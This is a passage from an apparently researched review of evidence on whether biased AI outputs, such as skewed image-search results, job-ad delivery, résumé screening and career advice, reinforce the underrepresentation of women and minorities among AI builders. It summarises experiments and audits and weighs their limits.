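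Engineers and researchers make those choices, not labellers. A company could recruit a perfectly representative group of labellers and lose much of their disagreement in a single line of code. Some developers also rely less on such ratings. Ali and colleagues point to Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write principles for the model to follow instead of letting people's disagreements shape it. The people who write the principles then have the influence that labellers would otherwise have had, and different writers can produce a different model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang and colleagues, compared a model trained on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans with one trained on principles written by Anthropic. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including gender, race and age.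 Because the study compared the public with a company, it can't show whether women's principles would produce a different model from men's.

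## Do biased AI outputs change beliefs about who belongs in technical work?

Pictures that show mostly men doing a job can make people more likely to think of it as a man's job. In experiments, the effect is large when people have never heard of the job, and small or absent when they already have a firm idea of it, as most people do of a programmer. Biased pictures from AI could add to underrepresentation among AI builders, because a girl who repeatedly sees male programmers might conclude that programming isn't for people like her and study something else. Researchers have mostly tested the earlier steps in this process, and have done less to test whether such pictures change what people study.

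AI-generated pictures of workers show too few women. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) asked the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for 100 faces of software developers. Only 2 were women, though women make up about 20% of American software developers. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025) found too many men in pictures of scientific and technical jobs from two other generators. A German wording that names both women and men reduced the skew but did not remove it. According to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), the generator Midjourney showed a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt gave just the job's name.

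It isn't always obvious what share of women would be accurate. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of image models, uses 46% women as its benchmark for "cleaner", but notes that the right figure depends on which kind of cleaner is meant. But for software developers, 2% women is too low by any reasonable benchmark.

### Wig-makers and gem-cutters

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) proposed a cycle in which an unequal society produces biased search results, the results bias people's decisions, and those decisions keep society unequal.

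They first compared countries. In August 2021 a research assistant used software that makes a computer appear to be abroad to search Google Images for "person" in the main language of 37 countries. Many languages have separate words for a male and a female doctor, but only one for a person. The assistant counted the men and women in the first 100 results for each country. Countries with more gender inequality, as measured by the World Economic Forum, tended to have more men in their results. The correlation was 0.47, and 0.50 when another assistant repeated the exercise in 52 countries three months later. Inequality could therefore account statistically for about a quarter of the variation between countries. Men made up about 90% of the people in the results for Hungary and Turkey, 50% for Iceland and Finland, and 30% for Belgium.

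The comparison suggests that search results reflect the society around them, but it doesn't support the first link, from underrepresentation among builders to bias in AI systems. Google built the search engine for every country, so the makeup of its staff can't easily explain why Turks see more men than Finns do. The pictures that people in each country put online are a likelier explanation, which would make this a case of common cause. Companies' choices probably matter too. Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, cite evidence that different search engines return very different results even under identical conditions.

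To test whether such results affect people, Vlasceanu and Amodio chose four jobs that Americans had no fixed ideas about: chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary (roughly, a candle-maker, a cloth-seller, a wig-maker and a gem-cutter). In the main experiment, 130 Americans said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, looked at a mocked-up page of Google results, and answered again. For each job, the page showed either nine men for every woman or equal numbers, chosen at random. The participants then said who was most likely to be hired and chose between a male and a female applicant from their photographs.

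| Answers naming a woman | Mostly male pictures | Balanced pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Typical worker, before the pictures | 36% | 39% |
| Typical worker, after the pictures | 31% | 58% |
| Most likely to be hired | 27% | 56% |
| Participant's own choice of applicant | 39% | 64% |

(The paper gives the second row directly, and the other percentages follow from its test statistics.)

A 25-percentage-point gap in hiring choices is large for one look at a page of pictures. But the mostly male pictures barely changed people's idea of the typical worker, and the drop from 36% to 31% could easily be chance. People already assumed that a wig-maker was a man, and the balanced pictures changed their minds. Nobody chose between applicants before seeing the pictures, so the experiment can't show whether the mostly male pictures hurt the women applicants or the balanced ones helped them.

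Two further experiments, with 137 and 128 people, compared pages of pictures showing mostly men with pages showing 70% women. In the first, the mostly male pictures pushed beliefs further towards men, but the mostly female pictures pushed them about three times as far towards women. In the second, people also chose women applicants more often after seeing mostly women.

Effects this large probably depend on how obscure the jobs are. Someone who has never heard of a peruker and then sees nine men and one woman at work has good reason to revise their guess about who does the job. Preferring the male applicant is much harder to justify. Most people already know something about nurses and engineers. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, studied more ordinary occupations. According to Ulloa and colleagues, the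 search results in that study shifted people's estimates of who does a job by only about 7%.

Vlasceanu and Amodio measured two parts of the proposed cycle, the correlation between inequality and search results and the effect of pictures on beliefs and pretend hiring. They inferred that hiring choices like these make a country less equal and its next search results more male. The link between the two measured parts is also incomplete, because the 90% and 50% came from searches for "person", and the researchers arranged photographs of workers such as wig-makers to match. The study therefore doesn't show that Google returns nine men for every woman in any of these jobs. Participants also acted only as employers and weren't asked whether they would like to do the jobs themselves.

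### Looking up real jobs

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) used familiar occupations, including programmer, systems analyst and mathematician. They first compared Google Images with American labour statistics. Across the 685 occupations they could match, the average was equivalent to about 54% men in the workforce and 57.5% in Google Images. This exaggeration is modest, and much smaller than Stable Diffusion's for software developers.

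In March 2022, 423 Americans took part in an experiment. Each participant in the main groups looked up 22 occupations, using either Google Images to find pictures or Google News to find written descriptions. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated the gender they associated with an occupation on a scale from -1 (female) to 1 (male).

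People who had searched for pictures gave ratings that were 0.06 further from neutral than those of the other two groups, or 3% of the scale's full range. The pictures they found were 0.42 more gendered than the written descriptions, so only about a seventh of the extra skew in what they saw appeared in their beliefs. A firmer belief that models are women raises the average distance from neutral as much as a firmer belief that programmers are men, so the average doesn't show how much anyone's view of programming changed.

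Written descriptions had no detectable effect compared with the control topics, apples and guitars. Text can describe a programmer without mentioning the programmer's sex, which a photograph usually reveals. This suggests that a chatbot's written answers might shift beliefs less than an image generator's pictures. But a chatbot can also tailor its answers to the user, which the experiment didn't test.

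Participants then took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that Cowgill and colleagues also gave their engineers. This version measured how readily people link men with science and women with the liberal arts, and its science words included "computing" and "artificial intelligence". The picture group scored 0.11 higher than the control group. It scored 0.05 higher than the text group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

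Three days later, participants took the implicit test again, and only the picture group still showed a stronger bias than the control group. This is weak evidence that the effect outlasts the session. Guilbeault and colleagues did not measure stated beliefs again, so those might have faded by then. They call their implicit results "suggestive" and put more weight on the stated beliefs, partly because the implicit scores were less stable across their studies.

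### Younger women, older men

Pictures can mislead people about how senior women are, as well as how many there are. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos and found that women consistently looked younger than men, although the US Census shows no systematic age difference between women and men at work. If people come to picture a senior engineer as an older man, the harm may fall on women seeking promotion to senior jobs, where women are scarcest.

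In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched for and uploaded pictures of jobs, then estimated the average age of people who do them. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man.

Participants chose their own pictures, so that figure does not isolate the pictures' effect. The researchers randomly assigned people to look up jobs or apples, but someone who already imagines a young dancer may well pick a picture of a young woman. The differences from the control group were smaller. Participants' age estimates were 1.75 years lower than the control group's when they had uploaded a picture of a woman, and 0.64 years higher when they had uploaded one of a man. Even the control group thought that workers in "women's" jobs were 2.15 years younger. After the researchers allowed for this existing belief, searching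 for pictures widened the gap by 0.84 years. This is the study's closest estimate of the pictures' effect, but it still depends on which ones participants picked.

In June 2024, the researchers also had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write résumés for 54 occupations. In 34,560 résumés for named applicants, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.92 years less experience. ChatGPT then scored the résumés out of 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, or one point over 25 years. Young women scored higher than young men, so the scores would be unlikely to keep women out of a first job.

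The applicants were invented, and a real woman would supply her own dates. The study also didn't test whether reading such résumés changes anyone's beliefs. In Walsh's article for the University of California, Solène Delecourt, one of the researchers, suggests that online misrepresentation "could be widening gaps in the labor market". The article also raises the possibility that children absorb biased ideas about jobs. Both worries are reasonable, but the experiment involved adults and did not follow anyone into the labour market.

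### When stereotyped pictures change nothing

Sim and colleagues ran the most direct test of how AI-generated pictures affect beliefs, with 1,881 participants in three studies. Participants thought they were evaluating a new image generator. They picked prompts from a list that included 12 jobs, such as software developer, physicist and nurse, and looked at four pictures for each prompt. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion, but the researchers controlled how many showed women.

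Participants then took an implicit test of how strongly they linked men with brilliance, with higher scores meaning a stronger link. Leslie, Cimpian and colleagues connected this stereotype with the low share of women in some academic disciplines.

| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures | | 0.18 | |
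| Four people who fit the stereotype | 0.18 | | |
| Three who fit it and one chosen at random | 0.15 | | |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| Four people who contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not raise the scores. The study was large enough for its results to make an increase of more than about 0.16 standard deviations unlikely in the group that saw only stereotyped people. Participants' stated views on men, women and genius didn't change either.

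The comparison between stereotyped and balanced pictures matters most for the return link, because a company that fixed its image generator would probably aim for something like balance. If anything, people who saw balanced pictures scored slightly higher on the stereotype about brilliance. The study therefore gives no reason to think that such a fix would weaken the stereotype, at least after one session.

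Pictures that contradicted the stereotype looked more promising at first, lowering scores in Study 1 by 0.29 standard deviations compared with pictures of objects. In Study 2, people who saw them scored only just significantly lower than people who saw no pictures, and not significantly lower than people who saw objects. In Study 3 the effect disappeared. Averaging the three comparisons with the objects group gives a drop of about 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error that just includes zero.

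Sim and colleagues note that they ran Study 3 in February 2025, shortly after a presidential inauguration, when participants may have been worn out by news about diversity and AI. Another possible explanation is that chance exaggerated the first result. The average score of people who saw only objects fell by 0.06 between Study 1 and Study 3, more than half the size of the original effect, although their pictures had not changed.

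Few people would want a product built this way anyway. When participants in Study 3 chose a policy for image generators, only 4% wanted pictures that contradict the stereotype, while 44% wanted pictures that match the real workforce and 32% wanted equal numbers of women and men.

### Have adults already absorbed the stereotype?

Sim and colleagues suggest that stereotyped pictures have no effect because people already hold the stereotype so firmly that a little more exposure adds nothing. An adult who has seen male physicists for decades would learn little from four more pictures of them. The proposed limit is in people's beliefs, not in the test, whose scale goes far higher than 0.2. This explanation fits Vlasceanu and Amodio's main experiment, in which mostly male pictures did not change an assumption that was already male.

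The ceiling explanation fits Sim and colleagues' next experiment less well, because the male pictures did strengthen an assumption of this kind. They also didn't test people before showing them the pictures, so they couldn't check whether those with weaker stereotypes changed more. If the ceiling explanation is right, young children should be easier to influence than adults. But research they cite finds the stereotype about brilliance in children as young as six, which leaves little time before it takes hold. For now, the results fit the ceiling explanation about as well as they fit the simpler view that a few dozen pictures have little effect.

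Either way, the finding weakens the case for the return link. If adults have already learned the stereotype from society, biased AI adds little to it. Supporters of the loop would have to argue that AI matters mainly for children, or that it sustains a stereotype that would otherwise fade.

Another reason for caution is that psychologists disagree about how reliable the implicit test is. This version compares brilliance with friendliness, so a score could fall because people link men less with brilliance or because they link women less with friendliness. In a 2019 meta-analysis of nearly 500 studies, Patrick Forscher and colleagues found that procedures could shift implicit scores, but found little evidence that those shifts changed behaviour. Likewise, pictures might affect someone's choice of degree without changing their score.

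The Guilbeault and Sim results also conflict less than they seem to, because Guilbeault and colleagues asked which gender people associate with a job, while Sim and colleagues measured whether people link men with genius. Someone can learn from Google that most programmers are men without concluding that men are cleverer. Believing that most programmers are men may still discourage women by making them expect to be outnumbered rather than doubt their ability.

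Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more often were also more likely to endorse the brilliance stereotype and to score higher on measures of sexism. They say this hints at long-term effects of repeated exposure, but acknowledge that it is only a correlation. In Study 2 the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.21, so frequency of use could account statistically for less than 5% of the differences between people.

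Causation could also run the other way, if people who hold sexist views are more drawn to these tools. Sex could explain part of the correlation too. Men endorsed the stereotype more than women did, and if they also use image generators more, the correlation would appear even if the pictures had no effect. The question about frequency also didn't cover what people generated, so some frequent users may have seen few stereotyped physicists.

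### Feeling out of place

A woman may know that most programmers are men and still want to become a programmer. Her beliefs about herself matter more to her career than her beliefs about programmers in general.

Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, studied how image search results for common occupations affect people's sense of belonging. They found that a field with 50% women would have about 42% women in its search results, and that people of colour made up 16% of the results for an occupation where they were 22% of workers. The figures for women had improved little since Kay and colleagues collected theirs in 2015. Metaxa and colleagues then showed people results with different proportions of women and people of colour, and asked what they thought of the occupation and whether they felt they would belong in it.

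Both proportions made a difference, and so did the participant's own race and gender. In Stanford HAI's profile *Danaë Metaxa* (2021), the lead researcher explains that women and people of colour were more likely to feel alienated when people like them were underrepresented. This finding is more relevant than the hiring games to whether biased AI reinforces underrepresentation, because it concerns the reactions of potential recruits. It also covers race, which the other experiments leave out. But a feeling of not belonging, reported just after looking at a page of pictures, may not affect a decision about work.

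*Gender-Inclusive Design* (Metaxa-Kakavouli, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier experiment that came closer to such a decision. It used two web pages for an introductory computer science course, with the same content but different designs, one of which people perceived as masculine. Young women who saw that page felt less that they belonged and were less interested in both the course and computer science. They also worried more about how others would see their gender. Young men showed no similar effect.

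The experiment shows only that the look of a screen can affect women's interest in computing, since no AI system designed those pages. Cheryan and colleagues had found much the same effect with posters and video games in a real classroom. Pictures of programmers from an image generator would probably have a similar effect.

But these two experiments also suggest that the number of women in a picture may not be the main problem. Both changed the style of a place or page, not the ratio of women to men, and the stereotypical objects in Cheryan's experiment discouraged women even when no men were present. An image generator could show as many women programmers as men and still discourage girls if it put them all in dark rooms full of energy drinks, and an audit that only counted women and men would not detect the problem.

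### From a belief to a career

For biased output to reduce the number of women building AI by this route, several things have to happen in turn.

| Step | What these studies observed |
|---|---|
| AI systems show mostly men in technical jobs | Yes, in image search and, more strongly, in image generators |
| People see enough of this in daily life | Not measured, because the researchers arranged what people saw |
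| They change their idea of who does the job | Yes, a lot for obscure jobs and a little for familiar ones |
| The change lasts | For three days, on an implicit test only |
| Women or minorities feel less welcome or less interested | Belonging fell with skewed search results; interest fell with a masculine-looking web page |
| They choose a different course or job | Not measured |
| Fewer of them become or remain AI builders | Not measured |

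No single study followed the same people through more than a few of these steps, and most participants were older than the teenagers and students whose choices matter most here. Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants averaged about 40, and only about one in seven of Sim and colleagues' were under 25. People in their forties who change their minds about an occupation are unlikely to retrain for it. Teenagers and students may have weaker stereotypes, and they have more of their careers ahead of them.

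Effects also tend to shrink along a chain like this. If half of any change in belief carried over into interest, half of that into choice of degree, and half of that into choice of job, only an eighth of the original change would be left. For familiar jobs, the original change was small.

On the other hand, these experiments lasted minutes, while a teenager may see AI-generated pictures every day for years. Vlasceanu and Amodio think repeated exposure may have a cumulative effect. If so, single-session experiments could badly underestimate the return link. But if the ceiling explanation is right, each new picture has less effect than the one before, and years of exposure might add little. Single-session experiments can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

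## Do AI systems change who is hired for AI work, who enters it and who stays?

AI systems affect who sees advertisements for technical jobs and who gets an interview. Almost nobody has measured whether they also change the share of women or minorities among AI builders, so that effect is unknown. They could increase the share of women, since several recent hiring tools have favoured women.

### Who sees the advertisement

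*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2018) tested a Facebook advertisement offering information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advertiser asked Facebook to show it to both men and women in 191 countries. Men saw it about 2.5 million times and women about 2.0 million.

Lambrecht and Tucker attributed the gap to price. Advertisers compete in an auction for each viewer, and women cost more to reach, probably because they are more likely to buy something after clicking. A system that spends a budget as cheaply as possible will therefore show more advertisements to men. Lack of interest couldn't explain the gap, because women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did. Local prejudice didn't seem to explain it either, since the gap had no clear relation to women's education, employment or equality in each country.

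Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did, so they made up almost half of all clicks. If Facebook had shown it equally often to both sexes and click rates had stayed the same, women would have made up about 56% of clicks. The skew therefore reduced women's visits to the careers website, but by less than the view counts alone suggest.

An earlier presentation by Lambrecht and Tucker (2017) includes small tests on three other platforms.

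| Platform | Views by men | Views by women | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 56% |
| Google's display network | 38,000 | 26,817 | 59% |
| Instagram | 9,595 | 1,560 | 86% |
| Twitter | 66,243 | 52,363 | 56% |

Price fits poorly with the full loop as an explanation, because it involves no stereotype about women and technology, and a more diverse team at Facebook would not have changed what shops will pay to reach women. Such a team might have noticed the problem and corrected for it, but correcting it was difficult. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run a separate campaign for women, Facebook rejected it because aiming a job advertisement at one sex breaks American law.

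Stereotypes do contribute in other cases. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran the lumber and taxi advertisements that West and colleagues cited. They also ran others with photographs so faint that people saw only a white square, although a computer could still read the image. Across the United States, the audience was about 60% men when the hidden picture was stereotypically masculine and about 45% when it was stereotypically feminine. Viewers couldn't react to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's predictions about who would be interested must have caused the difference.

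Ali and colleagues advertised eleven jobs, including AI developer, so theirs is one of the few audits to cover AI work directly. The AI developer ad was not among the extreme cases they single out, such as ads for lumber jobs, whose audience was 90% male.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested whether the audience for a job advertisement is skewed only because more men are qualified. They advertised similar jobs at two companies at the same time. For software engineers they chose Netflix, where women held 35% of technical jobs, and the chip-maker Nvidia, where women were 19% of all staff. The jobs required similar qualifications, so a fair system should have shown both advertisements to about the same share of women. Facebook showed Netflix's to a higher share of women in all three trials.

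LinkedIn did not. In one LinkedIn trial, women made up about 53% of the identifiable viewers for both companies. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from viewers' counties, which was impossible for a third or more of the views. If engineers are more likely to look for work on LinkedIn than on Facebook, the LinkedIn result still matters more for AI jobs.

The Facebook result also doesn't show that women saw fewer engineering jobs overall. A system that shows Netflix's vacancies to women and Nvidia's to men could sort women and men into different companies without changing women's share of the profession. That sorting might still matter for AI, since Nvidia is much more central to the industry than Netflix.

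Tests in Europe found larger skews in other occupations. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes an experiment in which Facebook showed a truck-driving job ad to 4,864 men and 386 women. In Britain, the campaign group Global Witness found that men made up 96% of the audience for a mechanic's job ad and 75% for a pilot's. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion that October, which Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

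In the United States, Meta agreed in 2022 to settle a case about housing advertisements by building a system that adjusts its bids when an audience becomes too skewed. It later voluntarily extended the system to job advertisements. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system by running a hair-product advertisement, likely to reach mainly black women, under different labels. Black people made up 60–65% of the audience without the system, 43–44% when the label was housing and 55–60% when it was employment or credit. The correction therefore seems much weaker where the law does not require it, although the test repeated a single advertisement on three audiences and the advertisement was not for a job.

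Job boards also select which jobs people see. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) describes an audit of four Chinese boards by Shuo Zhang and Peter Kuhn, who used fictitious profiles that differed only by gender. They found that the jobs recommended only to women offered somewhat lower wages and called for less experience.

All these audits recorded only what people saw. None followed viewers to find out who applied for a job or got one, so the effect on the makeup of the AI workforce is unmeasured at this stage. It could be small, because people actively looking for AI work can search for vacancies themselves.

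### Why résumé audits disagree

A language model may help decide which applicants get an interview. Researchers test language models for bias by giving them the same résumé under different names, and different studies have found opposite results.

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models across nine occupations. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85% of the comparisons and black names in 9%, while male names had one in 52% and female names in 11%. These percentages measure how often a group had an advantage, not how large the advantage was or what share of places the group got.

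Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found bias in the same direction in an old model and in the opposite direction in most newer ones. They asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real entry-level jobs. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, called back white names 2.1 percentage points more often than black names, and male names 1.9 points more often than female names. None of the newer models significantly favoured white or male names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), set in a Japanese context, also reports higher scores for women.

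| Audit | Task | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Rank résumés by similarity to a job description | Men usually ahead where there was a difference | White names usually ahead |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Answer yes or no to each applicant | Men ahead by 1.9 points | White names ahead by 2.1 points |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Answer yes or no to each applicant | Women ahead in 10 of 12, by up to 5.8 points | Black names ahead in 9 of 13, by up to 3.0 points |
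| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Score each applicant | Women clearly ahead in 4 of 5 models | – |

The studies probably disagree partly because they tested different types of model. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar they are. Chatbots are also trained in how to behave, which often includes avoiding discrimination. Gao and colleagues suggest that this training first overcorrected for bias, and that newer methods are bringing models back towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that account, favouring white names in 2023 and black names in 2024, and showing no clear gap in 2026. But the audit included only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5. Models from the same company and year can also differ. Meta's small Llama 3.1 favoured black names by 3 points, while its larger Llama 3.3, released four months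 later, showed no clear racial gap.

The effect of a model's bias also depends on whether applicants are judged separately or against each other. Suppose a model scores two otherwise identical applicants 8.1 and 8.0 because of their names. An employer who interviews everyone above 7 will interview both, but an employer who takes only the higher scorer will pick the same one every time. This may be why models consistently preferred women in David Rozado's test, which made them choose between a man and a woman. When GPT-3.5 judged applicants one at a time, the name made no difference to its answer in 94% of the black–white pairs.

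Results can also depend on the résumé. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares résumés with names to the same résumés without them. One Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower when the résumé had a man's or a woman's name than when it had none. One Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant for a human resources job higher with either name. Auditors who used only one of these résumés would have got an incomplete picture of how names affect scores.

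The wording of job advertisements is another influence, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Six models played job seekers of different races and genders and rated their interest in an advertisement from 1 to 10. When the wording was subtly exclusionary, black personas gave the lowest ratings, 6.80 for women and 6.78 for men. Ratings from women and men of the same race never differed by more than 0.16 points, so an audit that varied only gender would have missed most of the difference.

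### What a preference would do to the loop

A tool that prefers men would lower women's share of AI jobs if employers used it to fill those jobs, which is the effect the return link requires. A tool that prefers women is also biased, but it would raise their share and work against the loop. The two preferences would not cancel out neatly across an industry, because each employer uses particular models for particular jobs.

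The size of the effect depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose women make up 25% of applicants for an AI job, and a screening tool passes 52% of the women and 50% of the men. Women would then be 25.7% of those who pass, barely more than their share of applicants. If the tool passed 7% of the women and 5% of the men, women would be 32% of those who pass. If it passed 5% of the women and 7% of the men, they would be 19%. The gap is two percentage points in each case, but it changes women's share far more when few applicants pass, as is likely for sought-after jobs at AI laboratories.

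A hiring tool's effect also depends on how the recruiters it replaces treat applicants. In a field experiment with large American companies, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters found that employers contacted applicants with white names about 2 percentage points more often than those with black names. Gao and colleagues, who modelled their audit on that experiment, put the gap within employers at 1.6 points. Replacing recruiters at such a company with a model that had no racial gap would therefore improve black applicants' chances, and even GPT-3.5 would have made them only slightly worse.

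None of this shows that commercial hiring software is fair. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to many of the largest American companies, must face claims of discrimination against black, female and older applicants. The ruling doesn't decide whether the claims are true.

### What happens when employers use AI

Field experiments are more useful than résumé audits because real people apply and can drop out. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024), job seekers applied for a web developer job. The researchers told some that AI would assess their application and others that people would. Telling applicants about the AI narrowed the gap between men's and women's completion rates by 36%, partly because fewer men finished. Surveys suggested that women expected less bias from AI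 than from people.

The researchers then asked people who worked in technology to evaluate the applications. These evaluators scored women lower than men only when they could see names. Showing them the AI's scores removed the gap even when names were visible. Together, the changes raised women's representation among the top tenth of applicants by 160%.

This result supports the idea that AI can help women into technical work rather than keeping them out. The effect depends partly on women trusting the software. If news about biased hiring tools persuades them that AI is worse than a human recruiter, they might stop applying, whether or not the tool is biased.

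A larger experiment found effects in both directions. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited some applicants to record answers to interview questions, some to do a live online interview and some to continue without an interview. Compared with no interview, recorded interviews reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, and live interviews reduced it by 17 points. Women were 5 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

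Women made up 21% of the applicants for the programming job. If about 40% of people completed the recorded interview, and women's completion rate was 5 percentage points lower than men's, women would make up about 19% of those who completed it. This drop would come from the interview format, not from biased scores, so it would occur even if people did all the marking.

When professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool assessed the completed interviews, the AI scored women and underrepresented minorities higher than the recruiters did. Shortlists based on its scores had over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more minority candidates. Its scores also predicted applicants' job success a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did, so the higher scores for women don't appear to be simply favoritism. In this experiment, the gain from the scoring was larger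 than the loss from the interview format.

Other tools have done worse than people. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from AI matching alone, and more human deliberation made the lists fairer still. Searching a database is a different task from marking an interview, and a matching system may rely more on career histories, which already differ between men and women.

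The design of a screening tool can affect whether it selects more or fewer applicants from underrepresented groups. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman used past applications to a large company, including some for data science jobs, to simulate different screening programs. A standard program that learned from past hires selected far fewer black and Hispanic applicants than the company's recruiters had. A program that gave extra weight to applicants it knew little about selected more of them, and the quality of its choices also improved. Both programs used the same records, so the difference came from a choice that builders make. The standard program behaves much like the one in Gebru's hiring argument, and the alternative shows that the spiral isn't inevitable.

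*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to AI work. A recruitment platform advertised four technical jobs, including machine learning engineer and data engineer, and an AI interviewed 1,108 applicants. Some recruiters saw the AI's reports, while others saw only résumés and résumé scores. Of the candidates shortlisted with the reports, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without them. The main outcome was the quality of the shortlist, not its makeup. The experiment would also have been too small to detect a modest effect on the share of women hired, since the difference in pass rates had a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

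Experiments have included programmers and machine learning engineers, but they have mostly measured who completes an interview and who makes a shortlist. None has shown a change in the makeup of an AI team. They also do not cover how the leading laboratories recruit senior researchers, who may get jobs through published papers and personal contacts without any software ranking their résumés.

### Advice about careers

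People also ask chatbots what work they should do. Abel Salinas and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA to suggest jobs for people of different genders and nationalities. Both tended to suggest secretarial work to women and low-paid work to Mexicans. Advice like that could steer people away from AI jobs before they apply.

A more recent test, described in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026), gave less cause for concern. It used profiles of Italian graduates that listed age, field and level of experience. Gender had no statistically significant effect on the job titles or categories the AI suggested, though it did affect the adjectives used to describe the graduates. When a profile lists senior technical experience, gender adds little to a prediction of which jobs would suit the person.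 A fifteen-year-old asking what to study has no such experience to list, so advice to school pupils may be more stereotyped than advice to graduates.

AI models can also give biased advice about pay. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Aleksandra Sorokovikova and colleagues found only small differences when models answered test questions under different personas, but clear ones when the models advised people on what salary to ask for. The models often suggested lower salaries to women than to equally qualified men. Dissatisfaction with pay is one of the main reasons women leave engineering, so such advice might affect who stays in AI as well as who enters it.

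These audits record what a model suggests, but not whether people follow the suggestion. In practice, users may also have told the chatbot nothing about their gender. No one has yet linked a chatbot's advice to a choice of degree or an AI job.

### Does using AI lead to building it?

Women were slower than men to start using generative AI. In *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues combined 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people and found a gap in almost every region and occupation. Women made up about 42% of visitors to ChatGPT's website between late 2022 and May 2024. In a Kenyan experiment, women were still less likely than men to use ChatGPT when the researchers gave both the same opportunity.

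Among ChatGPT's users as a whole, the gender gap has since closed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) estimates users' gender from first names in OpenAI's own records. In the first few months after ChatGPT's release, about 80% of active users had typically masculine names. By the middle of 2025, slightly more than half had typically feminine ones. The early gap is therefore outdated as evidence of a lasting barrier. Still, equal numbers of users don't imply equal use, and men may still be more likely to use AI for programming.

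Racial differences in ChatGPT use don't match underrepresentation among AI builders either. In a late 2024 Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers, 31% of black and Hispanic respondents said they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, compared with 22% of white respondents.

A gap between men's and women's use of AI is evidence that biased AI reinforces underrepresentation only if biased AI caused the gap, and there are other possible causes. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (2024), Daniel Carvajal, Catalina Franco and Siri Isaksson surveyed students at a Norwegian business school and found that banning ChatGPT would widen the gap between men's and women's intended use. That points to differences in how students respond to rules, not to ChatGPT's output about women.

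There are also many steps between using a chatbot and building one. Use might lead people into AI work by making programming easier to learn or by giving them skills that employers want, but recent figures don't yet show such an effect. Women went from a small minority of ChatGPT's users to about half in less than three years, while their share of AI talent stayed mostly flat. Three years is too short for a new interest to turn into a degree and a job, so this is only weak evidence that use makes no difference. A proper test would follow users and non-users into their careers.

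### Leaving over harmful systems

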